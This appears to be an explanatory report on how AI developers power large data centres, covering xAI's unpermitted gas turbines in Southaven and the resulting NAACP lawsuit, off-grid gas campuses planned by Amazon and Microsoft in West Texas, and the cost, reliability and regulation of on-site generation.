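A developer that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. Suppose two sites each hold a full copy of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each site processes half the data for a training step and calculates a correction for every parameter. The sites then exchange and average their corrections so both copies stay identical.

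At 2 bytes per correction, each site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, to the other. Sending that in 10 seconds requires a connection of 1.6 terabits a second. A modern pair of optical fibres can carry around 20 terabits a second, so the exchange would take less than a second. That is fast enough if a training step takes tens of seconds.

Distance matters little in this arrangement, because the sites exchange corrections only once per step. Splitting a single copy of the model between sites would be much slower, because the chips would need to exchange results at every layer. With 400 exchanges in one pass, the 5-millisecond delay over 1,000 km would add 2 seconds to each pass, and a step can involve many passes. Developers therefore keep those exchanges within a site.

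Sites can also do several steps on their own before they average their results. Averaging every hundred steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold, but the sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computing. Every site also has to wait for the slowest one, so a cooling failure at one could stop them all.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It concludes that developers will probably build sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this. Companies have demonstrated decentralised training on a smaller scale. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, a model family from 2025, describes synchronised training on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. Microsoft is going further by connecting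 sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network so they can work as one supercomputer, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*.

Splitting a training run across several sites gets around a shortage of power lines at one location, but not a national shortage of power stations, because ten 1 GW sites need as much electricity as one 10 GW site. For now, the largest runs are probably not much smaller than they would have been with plentiful power, though the need to find it may have delayed them and made them more expensive.

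### What power costs compared with delay

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI models a site with 1 GW of computing equipment and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase of chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. The model assumes that the site uses 71% of its capacity on average, has a PUE of 1.14 and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is therefore:

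**1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year**

Electricity is about 7% of the total. If the chips last only three years, the total rises to about $13 billion a year and electricity falls to less than 5% of it. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a higher electricity estimate of $1.3 billion a year from the research firm Bernstein. That figure assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and matches a site that draws 1 GW all year. Even then, electricity would be only about 14% of the total cost in Epoch's model.

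A developer can therefore pay far more than the normal price to get power sooner. Paying double for five years would cost the site in Epoch's model an extra $3 billion. A year of idle chips would cost about $5 billion in lost value, so the expensive power is worth buying if it gets the site running at least seven months earlier. The advantage is smaller if the developer knows about the delay in time to postpone its chip order or send the chips elsewhere, though it still loses the site's revenue or head start.

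The same reasoning applies to equipment, since transformers, switchgear and batteries make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Techstrong.it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site generating equipment now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to keep their place in the queue. Smaller developers often cannot afford to tie up that much money, so they wait longer.

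## Gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centres

xAI has gone further than most developers in paying for speed. To run its data centres around Memphis before the grid could supply them, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. By July 2026 it had 69 of these in Southaven, Mississippi, and none had an air pollution permit.

### From a Memphis factory to Southaven

In 2024, xAI needed a data centre to train its chatbot, Grok. Building one from scratch could have taken up to two years, so the company looked for an empty factory instead, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. xAI chose a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis, now known as Colossus 1, and had 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running there within 122 days.

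A cluster of that size needs about 168 MW, by the formula given earlier. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, could supply only about 50 MW at first. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that generates the region's power, approved 150 MW in November 2024, when the cluster was already running. xAI made up the difference with turbines.

In early 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines at its Memphis site. Four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and found 35 turbines. The group threatened to sue, and in July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department approved the 15 permanent turbines. One of the group's lawyers told Scientific American that dozens of temporary turbines left Memphis around the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

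Those machines were for Colossus 2, a second data centre in Tennessee, just north of the state line. xAI put its gas-fired power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. A senior manager at xAI described the plan as copy and paste from Colossus 1.

Crossing the state line also put the turbines under a different regulator, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. On 25 July 2025, xAI told the department what it intended to build. Four days later, the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines did not need permits. These dates come from the *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI over the plant.

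| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 |
| December 2025 | 27 |
| April 2026 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 60 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

The figures for the first four months of growth come from xAI's consultants, the April figure comes from aerial photographs, and the later figures come from the state. The newer turbines are also larger. The first 27 could generate at least 495 MW, an average of about 18 MW each. By July the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, so the 42 turbines that xAI added in 2026 must average about 30 MW.

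Meanwhile, xAI applied to build a permanent plant on the same land. More than 300 people came to the public hearing in February 2026, and every speaker opposed the plan. On 10 March, the state's permit board approved 41 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 MW. The board upheld its decision in November after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

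### How turbines, batteries and the grid share the load

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a shaft, which drives the compressor and a generator. Trailer-mounted turbines leave the factory almost complete. Each weighs more than 90 tonnes and is more than 30 metres long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On site, workers connect each one to a gas pipe, a control system and a transformer (some of Colossus's transformers are Chinese-made).

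Suppose a data centre needs 310 MW and the grid can supply 150 MW. Eight 20 MW turbines running at full power provide the other 160 MW. If one breaks down, the site is 20 MW short, and a spare turbine may take ten minutes to start. Batteries can fill the gap for those ten minutes with only 3.3 MWh of energy.

A single Megapack, the container-sized Tesla battery that xAI uses, stores slightly more than that. But it can deliver only about 2 MW, so the site needs ten. Batteries also absorb rapid changes in the chips' power demand, which turbines are too slow to follow.

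Even a partial grid connection reduces the number of turbines the site has to buy and keep in reserve. The utility can also expand the connection later, and when it finishes another substation, the developer can remove some of the trailer-mounted turbines.

### Quicker to install, but less efficient

A gas turbine's exhaust is hot enough to boil water. Large modern gas plants use it to make steam for a second turbine, an arrangement called combined cycle. They can be about 1.5 times as efficient as the portable turbines at Southaven, which waste this heat. But a combined-cycle plant also needs boilers, a steam turbine and a condenser, and takes years to build.

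For xAI, the wasted fuel costs little compared with a delay. Assume that the first 27 turbines ran at full power all year and turned 37% of the gas's energy into electricity. Each megawatt-hour would take 9.2 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas, compared with 6.1 million at a combined-cycle plant. At $4 per million BTU, the extra fuel would cost:

**4.34 million MWh × (9.2 − 6.1) × $4 ≈ $54 million a year**

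With a PUE of 1.2, the same 495 MW supports about 410 MW of computing. At the earlier estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt per year, that hardware would lose about $2 billion in value if it sat idle for a year, so waiting for the better plant would not be worthwhile at any plausible gas price.

Burning the extra gas would also release about 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and other people would bear the harm. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, called xAI's method a "quick and dirty approach" in an interview with Scientific American.

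### How turbines form nitrogen oxides

The pollutants at the centre of the dispute are nitrogen oxides, or NOx. Natural gas contains very little nitrogen, so nearly all of it comes from the air. Nitrogen molecules are hard to break apart, but above roughly 1,500 °C, oxygen atoms in the flame can do it:

**N₂ + O → NO + N**

**N + O₂ → NO + O**

The second reaction releases an oxygen atom, which can react with another nitrogen molecule. The first reaction needs a lot of energy, so its rate rises steeply with temperature and the hottest parts of the flame make most of the NOx.

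Outdoors, nitric oxide (NO) turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), which irritates the lungs. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Ozone builds up over hot, sunny days when organic vapours are present. NOx also helps form fine particles.

One way to reduce NOx is to keep the flame cooler, which manufacturers do by mixing the gas with plenty of air before it burns or by injecting water. But if the flame is too cool, it produces more carbon monoxide.

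The other way is to clean the exhaust. In selective catalytic reduction, the operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst:

**4NO + 4NH₃ + O₂ → 4N₂ + 6H₂O**

Selective catalytic reduction typically removes about 90% of the NOx. It requires a bulky catalyst housing, a supply of ammonia and careful control of the exhaust temperature, all of which make a portable turbine harder to move. In April 2026, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines at Southaven had suitable controls, according to the NAACP's engineer.

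The pollution controls planned for the permanent plant could greatly reduce NOx emissions per megawatt-hour. At full output all year, its 41 turbines could emit about 0.04 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.36 kg for the first 27 temporary turbines.

### Whether the turbines needed permits first

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a permit to build a major stationary source of pollution. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), a plant like this one counts as major if it could emit 250 US tons (227 tonnes) of a pollutant in a year. The permit would have required xAI to use the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and give the public a chance to comment.

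The first 27 turbines could emit an average of 64 tons of NOx each, well below the threshold, but together they could emit about seven times it. The case therefore depends on whether the turbines are stationary and whether they count as one plant.

Mississippi's letter gave two reasons for exempting the turbines. Each would stay on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would leave within 12 months, which made it "temporary". William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, summed up this view to Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

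The NAACP replies that the trailers do not move while the turbines run. Federal emission standards count a turbine as stationary unless it propels itself, or is meant to be propelled, while it works. A stationary turbine can be "mounted on a vehicle for portability" under these standards. The NAACP also argues that the law does not exempt a major source merely because its owner plans to remove it.

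In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated those standards and said that temporary turbines above federal emission thresholds may still need permits. Earthjustice, whose lawyers are suing xAI, goes further in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, saying the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. The rule made the "mobile" argument harder to defend, but it did not by itself prove that xAI had broken the law, because emission standards and construction permits are separate requirements.

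The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, and in May it asked for an injunction to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls. It is also seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

At one violation a day, a year of penalties would total $45 million. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent computing at the two Colossus sites, so a little over a day's rent would cover those penalties. A court might count several violations a day, but the requested injunction is still the part of the suit most likely to change what xAI does. Earthjustice lists no ruling on it so far.

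In the latest ruling, on 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that its turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind were unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The decision does not find xAI liable, but unless a higher court disagrees, xAI has lost its main defence.

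Mississippi's regulator has not changed its position. It told Mississippi Today that it was not a party to the case, that the order did not bind it, and that it would make sure its policies complied with the law once the litigation ended (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026).

Getting a permit first would have delayed xAI by months rather than years. It applied for the permanent plant on 22 August 2025 and had the permit by 11 March 2026, less than seven months later. Keeping 410 MW of computing idle for that long would have cost xAI roughly $1.1 billion in lost hardware value. This gave it a strong incentive to start early, although fitting controls to the temporary turbines might have taken even longer than getting the permit. Construction has delayed the permanent plant more than the permit did. Four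 months after approval, at least 27 of the 41 turbines were still being built.

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the suit

On 15 June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking that the federal government be allowed to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The department argued that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. In a supporting declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

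DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Pentagon disclosed it had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. xAI warned that Grok would largely stop working if the site abruptly lost power, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

These are reasons to avoid a sudden shutdown, but they barely affect whether xAI needed a permit. A judge could order it to add controls or remove the turbines in stages. xAI would also have some choice over which services lost power. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 GPUs, and Colossus 2 is thought to have over twice as many. Anthropic's contract covers about 325,000, so xAI rents out up to half of its GPUs at the two sites. Taking them back for Grok would break a valuable contract, but it might keep the military's service running.

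The EPA joined the Justice Department's motion in July, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Six months earlier, the agency had said that turbines like these may need permits. The White House had also been encouraging AI companies to supply their own power. In March, xAI signed the White House's voluntary pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the electricity its data centres need.

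Mississippi opposes the suit too. The state sees it as a threat to its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*. Governor Tate Reeves has called xAI's expansion in Southaven, worth more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in the state's history.

On 20 October, Brown allowed the federal government to join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). Three days later, the Justice Department asked the court to declare that the suit could not go ahead over its objection, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch authority over enforcing federal law (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)).

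On 30 October, Brown rejected a similar argument from xAI, reasoning that people who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising the government's executive power. The government had already gone to a federal appeals court over its request to join the case, and xAI urged that court to pause the suit (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

### What the pollution figures measure

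Most of the published emissions figures are maximums, which assume that every turbine runs nonstop at full power all year. In court papers, the NAACP's engineer calculated such totals for the temporary turbines. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons. The figure for the permanent plant comes from a modelling report that xAI's consultants prepared for its permit application.

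| Turbines | Maximum NOx, US tons a year | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| First 27 temporary units | 1,733 | NAACP's engineer |
| 33 temporary units, April 2026 | 2,508 | NAACP's engineer |
| 41 permanent units | almost 425 | xAI's consultants |

The law uses maximum emissions because a regulator has to decide on a permit before the plant has run. Actual emissions are probably lower, since some turbines are spares and large AI data centres do not run at full capacity all year. However, some turbines emit more NOx per megawatt-hour when they run well below full power.

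The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area. Its comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the plant's maximum emissions against the 743 tons that the next largest source actually emitted in a year. But the first 27 turbines would have passed 743 tons at 43% of their maximum, so the plant probably does rank first.

The amount of pollution residents breathe depends on the plant's emissions, the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance to the nearest homes. xAI's consultants modelled how pollution from the permanent plant would spread and found that it would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 km away.

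These levels are much stricter than the national health standards. Regulators use them to decide which plants need a fuller analysis, so exceeding one does not mean the air is unsafe. The NAACP infers that the temporary turbines, with about six times the NOx, must affect the area more. That is likely, but the model covered a different set of machines, so its results cannot simply be multiplied by six.

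Measurements of the air itself are scarce. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, installed three monitors at home. Over four months, fine-particle levels exceeded the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, according to a preliminary analysis reported by Scientific American.

The monitor readings could not show how much of this came from the turbines, because traffic, other industry and distant smoke also produce fine particles. Cheap sensors also often read too high in humid air. A better test would be to put monitors on several sides of the plant and check whether readings rose downwind when the turbines were running.

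The American Lung Association gave an F for ozone to both Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. Shelby County's grade covers 2022 to 2024, before any turbines ran in Southaven, so the area already had an ozone problem when those turbines began adding NOx. DeSoto County still officially meets the national standards.

The NAACP bases its health case on general research that links these pollutants to asthma attacks, heart disease and early death. That research is strong, and it finds harm from fine particles even at low levels. But estimating how many people in Southaven have become ill would also require a reliable measure of how much pollution the turbines have added to the air people breathe.

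The noise is easier to trace to the plant. An acoustics firm found in March 2026 that low-frequency noise from the turbines could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Logsdon's children say the noise still keeps them awake. Residents have filed a separate class action over lost sleep and falling property values.

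### Replacing the temporary turbines

By the end of July 2026, the first turbines were about to reach Mississippi's 12-month limit, and the permanent plant was late. On 30 July, the state agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year. The extension undercuts the original exemption, under which the turbines counted as temporary because each would leave within 12 months.

The agreement also sets dates for removing the other temporary turbines. Bennett (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* that xAI had shut down 11 by the end of August. The 42 that it added in 2026 can stay into 2027, and the newest can stay until July of that year. The headline *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) could therefore give the impression that xAI will remove these turbines sooner than the agreement requires.

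The permanent plant will be cleaner, but it may be too small. Its capacity is about 1,200 MW, and Colossus 2 could need 1,500 to 1,900 MW at its peak. Once the temporary turbines are gone, xAI would need at least another 300 MW from the grid or other generators to meet that peak, plus reserves for breakdowns.

xAI is also building a third data centre, Macrohardrr, in Southaven. In August 2026, Mississippi's regulator sent the company two violation notices for starting construction in the city without the permits that protect waterways from runoff, one of them at the Macrohardrr site. Broadband Breakfast reports that the maximum penalty is $25,000 a day and that the company told investors the total could reach $6.1 million.

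## Off-grid gas campuses in West Texas

Amazon and Microsoft plan to open campuses in West Texas with no grid connection, whereas xAI combined its gas turbines in Memphis with a partial grid connection. The Texas sites are about 30 miles apart in the Permian Basin, an oil region where gas comes up with the oil and often sells very cheaply.

### What the two companies have built so far

The larger site is GW Ranch, on 8,000 acres of Pecos County. Its developer, Pacifico Energy, announced it in August 2025 as a 5 GW campus, and Texas issued an air permit for the gas plant in January 2026. The customer became public in August 2026, when Amazon filed plans for three data centre buildings. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, traced those filings to GW Ranch for the data firm Cleanview, and Amazon confirmed that it had acquired the site.

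News reports usually give the plant's size as 7.65 GW, the combined maximum output of its 35 turbines. Thomas notes that the permit also describes a nominal output of 5 GW. The difference leaves room for maintenance, breakdowns and hot days, when turbines produce less.

The permit allows 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*, compares this with the just over 20 million tons emitted in 2024 by an Alabama coal plant, then the country's dirtiest power station. If all 35 turbines run all year, the permitted amount is about half a ton per megawatt-hour, a normal rate for gas turbines of this kind. At an output of 5 GW, emissions would be about 22 million tons, close to the coal plant's.

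The smaller site is in Reeves County, where Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) announced a campus that will grow to about 2 GW over five to seven years. Chevron plans to supply it from a gas plant called Kilby under a 20-year contract (Chevron, 2026). In June, Chevron had not yet made its final investment decision or started construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026). But in August, Day and Chediak (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* that Chevron "is building" the plant.

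| | GW Ranch | Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 5 GW nominal, 7.65 GW maximum | 2.67 GW |
| Work on site | Land clearing by 24 July 2026 | None by 22 June 2026 |
| Commitments | Air permit; Amazon owns the site | Contract signed; investment decision due by end of 2026 |
| Target for first power | First half of 2027 | 2028 |

The 2027 target for GW Ranch, reported in Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*, looks ambitious because workers were still clearing land there in July. Both companies expect to connect to the grid eventually.

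The nearest thing to a working example is a much smaller site in Virginia, which the data centre company Vantage has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The turbines have a combined capacity of 132 MW.

### How much on-site generation to expect

Developers have planned far more on-site generation than they have built. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 US projects with about 90 GW of planned capacity. In mid-2026, 2 GW of that was running, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites, and another 1.1 GW was under construction. About 32 GW more had permits, and the remaining 53 GW was announced or in early planning.

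A permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Fermi America has approval for more than 5 GW of gas generation near Amarillo, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months because the company had no tenant. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that a Texas developer paid $900 for a standard permit for 560 MW of fuel cells and received it in less than four weeks. Another Texas project applied for a permit for 5,230 MW but had contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

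Cleanview expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later. Forecasts for 2030 differ much more. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) gives an estimate from the energy data company Enverus that on-site plants will serve 22.5 GW of data centre demand by then, or 36% of the growth from 2026. SemiAnalysis has counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders and expects on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028.

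Enverus forecasts only 5 GW of on-site supply for the whole ERCOT region by 2030. GW Ranch and Kilby alone would exceed that, so Enverus must expect large parts of such projects to open late or never. Some of the turbine orders SemiAnalysis reports may also have no site yet, since Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who buy turbines before they have one.

Cleanview, Enverus and SemiAnalysis all sell the data behind their estimates, and clients have more reason to buy it when the market is growing fast. Campaigners also have a reason to cite the full list of proposals. Argus' *Texas leads US push to power data centers with gas* (2026) reports a count of 143 GW from the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group. That count is useful for measuring what developers have proposed, but it is a poor forecast of what they will build.

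### What a site loses without a grid

Power stations rarely break down at the same time, so customers sharing a grid need fewer spare ones than they would separately. An off-grid site has to buy all of its own spare generating capacity.

It also loses most of the energy stored in spinning machines, known as inertia. Suppose 24 turbines of 50 MW share a 1,000 MW load equally, so each produces about 42 MW, and one suddenly stops. If the rotors store 4 megajoules (MJ) for each MW of capacity, the other 23 hold 4,600 MJ. Until their controls respond, the frequency falls at:

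**42 MW × 60 Hz ÷ (2 × 4,600 MJ) ≈ 0.27 Hz a second**

The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of the rotor's speed. At this rate the frequency would fall in about two and a half seconds to 59.3 Hz, where Ameren starts disconnecting customers. If the rotors on the Texas grid stored 200,000 MJ, the same loss would take almost two minutes to lower the frequency that far, even if no other power station reacted.

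Spare turbines can help within seconds only if they are already running. If all 24 share the load and one fails, each of the other 23 needs to add less than 2 MW. Batteries can cover the gap while the turbines increase their output. The finance chief of Joulent, which is developing Kilby with Chevron, calls its batteries a "synthetic reserve" in Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

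Short circuits are a less obvious problem. Circuit breakers detect them by the surge of current. According to Holbrook and colleagues, turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply only 1.2 to 2 times theirs, because their electronics limit it. A site powered only by these sources may fail to cut off short circuits unless it installs different protection or extra spinning machines.

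After a complete shutdown, an off-grid site has to restart without power from outside. Its operators need batteries or diesel generators to run the first turbine's pumps, fans and controls. They then have to add load in small steps so that the turbine does not stop again.

### Large turbines, small turbines, engines and fuel cells

The best equipment for a power station that runs all year is hard to get. The sizes in the table come mainly from Holbrook and colleagues, and the times to start of operation from Haubert. The efficiencies are typical engineering values for new equipment.

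| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time to operation | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbines in combined cycle | About 400 MW | Up to 80 months | 55–60% | Up to several hours from cold |
| Small turbines based on jet engines | 30–115 MW | 18–24 months | 35–40% | 5–8 minutes to ramp up |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 18–24 months | 40–48% | A few minutes from a standstill |
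| Fuel cells | Under 1 MW | 18–24 months | 50–60% | Need capacitors or batteries for sudden jumps |

Kilby will use mostly large turbines because Joulent's parent company, Engine No. 1, reserved about 4 GW of them before it had a customer. Anyone ordering now could wait seven or eight years, Argus reports. A buyer can also take over someone else's production slot, and in one such deal the buyer paid 16% more than the original contract price.

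Engines have become the usual alternative, partly because utilities rarely compete for them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 engines, each producing 4.25 MW. Engines need regular overhauls, so a site that runs them all year will always have some out of service.

Fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction without a flame, so they emit very little NOx and can get air permits more easily. They have not yet powered a site of this size on their own. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter, the delayed Oracle campus in New Mexico, would need 1.6 GW of supercapacitors to help its fuel cells keep up with changes in demand. The largest comparable installation has 58 MW.

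### How many spare units a site needs

A 1,000 MW load needs 20 units of 50 MW. If each works 95% of the time, all 20 work together only 36% of the time, so the site needs spares. When failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* units are out is:

**P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

With 22 units, the site has enough power if no more than two are out. The chances of having zero, one and two units out are 32.4%, 37.5% and 20.7%. These add up to 90.5%, so the site is short of power 9.5% of the time. The table applies the same method to other combinations.

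| Units | Capacity relative to load | Share of the time short of power | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 MW | 1.0 | 64% | 5,620 |
| 22 of 50 MW | 1.1 | 9.5% | 830 |
| 24 of 50 MW | 1.2 | 0.6% | 52 |
| 260 of 4.25 MW | 1.1 | 0.15% | 13 |
| 4 of 400 MW | 1.6 | 1.4% | 123 |

Small units need less spare capacity because the share out of service stays closer to its average and each failure removes less power. This explains why Enverus thinks engines and fuel cells need total capacity of as little as 1.1 times the load, against roughly 1.5 times for large turbines. But 1.1 times is far too little with 50 MW units.

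An operator may be able to avoid a blackout during a shortage by slowing the chips. In the 22-unit case, about three-quarters of the shortages leave the site just one 50 MW unit short. If the operator can slow the chips enough to cut the site's power use by 5%, the shortages that remain take up about 2% of the year.

The assumption of 95% may be too high. Gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year out of service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Much of that may be maintenance that grid plants schedule for mild weather, when the region has power to spare. An off-grid data centre has no season when it can spare power. If each unit worked only two-thirds of the time, 24 units would supply an average of 800 MW, and the site would need about 41 units to bring the risk back to 0.6%.

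A modest grid connection could replace many of these spares. With 250 MW from the grid, the site would need only 15 of its own units running at once. If it owned 20, each available 95% of the time, and the grid supply never failed, it would fall short for about three hours a year, much less than with 24 units and no grid connection.

Mishra (2025) reports in *Pacifico Energy unveils off-grid project for AI data centres* that the developer of GW Ranch promised "five nines", or power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. In the example, 28 units would achieve this on paper. Holbrook and colleagues report that actual projects expect only two or three nines while off the grid, or 9 to 88 hours of interruption a year, and one more nine after they connect to it.

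### When every unit fails together

All these sums assume that one unit's failure has no effect on the others. A shared gas pipeline breaks that assumption. If the pipeline is out for one day a year, the site is short of power for at least 24 hours, whether it has 24 units or 40. The chance of a shortage becomes:

**pipeline failure + (1 − pipeline failure) × shortage from unit failures**

A plant with 28 units would be available about 99.999% of the time if its gas supply never failed. With a pipeline that fails 0.27% of the time, its availability falls to about 99.73%.

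Kilby will get its gas through a roughly 20-mile pipeline from the Waha hub, a trading point where gas is cheap because producers lack pipelines to send it elsewhere. Joulent's finance chief told Argus that the short distance reduces concerns about fuel. A shorter pipeline does leave less to fail, but a freeze can stop the wells, processing plants and turbines at the same time.

In February 2021, a winter storm left nearly half of ERCOT's generating capacity out of service at the worst point. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC attributed 44% of the unplanned power plant outages and reductions across Texas and neighbouring states to freezing, and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with gas supply. Power cuts then shut down some gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the fuel supply further. An off-grid site could therefore lose its gas supply because of a grid blackout.

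If half of its units failed, the 24-unit site would have 600 MW left. If units failed independently, the chance of losing 12 or more at once would be well below one in a billion. A grid connection would probably not have helped the site in 2021, because ERCOT was cutting off up to 20,000 MW of demand.

A site can protect itself with a second pipeline from a different source, winter-proofed equipment or fuel stored on site. Storing enough fuel for a large campus is difficult. Judging by the gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe, 1,000 MW of engines burn about 200 million cubic feet a day, which would fill almost four Olympic pools as liquefied gas. Batteries are even less suited to a storm lasting several days. Pacifico plans 1.8 GW of them at GW Ranch. If they last four hours at full power, they could carry a 5 GW load for less than an hour and a half.

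### Who oversees an off-grid site

Most of the electricity regulation described so far depends on a grid connection. These campuses would use none of the interstate lines that FERC regulates, and Chevron will sell its power directly to the user instead of wholesale. NERC's standards apply to the users, owners and operators of an interconnected transmission network. On a plain reading, neither body's rules cover a site with no link to that network, but this reading has not been tested on campuses this large.

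Senate Bill 6, the Texas law on large loads, applies when a customer connects to the grid. ERCOT therefore cannot cut off an off-grid campus or use its spare turbines in an emergency. It has more control over sites that share a power station with the grid. By May 2026, regulators had approved two such arrangements in Texas. ERCOT can order both data centres to reduce their power use within 30 minutes, and can order the power stations to send their full output to the grid.

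Environmental and building rules still apply. The state's environmental regulator enforces the air permit, the Railroad Commission of Texas oversees pipelines, and a large plant also needs a federal operating permit that requires monitoring and reports. These agencies can learn what a plant burns and emits, but they would not normally learn how close it came to a blackout. No grid operator would investigate a failure and warn other sites with the same design. Amazon's link to GW Ranch became public through building filings, seven months after the plant received its permit.

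Whoever runs the power plant controls the site's electricity day to day. At Kilby, that will be Chevron's side of the contract, so Microsoft will depend on its power supplier much as it would on a utility. The gas supplier could also stop the site by closing a valve. A court or environmental regulator might order a shutdown for a legal violation, but that would take far longer than it takes a grid operator to open a breaker.

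Governor Greg Abbott has tightened the rules for data centres that use the public grid. In June 2026, he told the state's electricity regulators to make data centres pay for the infrastructure they need, and in August he announced a pause in approvals until the regulators had audited proposed projects. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, from the outlet that published Baddour (2026), reports that ERCOT expected to finish the audit in December. Webb reports that the pause could add months to the wait for grid power and that Abbott has encouraged data centres to build their own generation. The stricter rules could therefore push more of them outside ERCOT's control.

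### Whether data centres should stay on the grid

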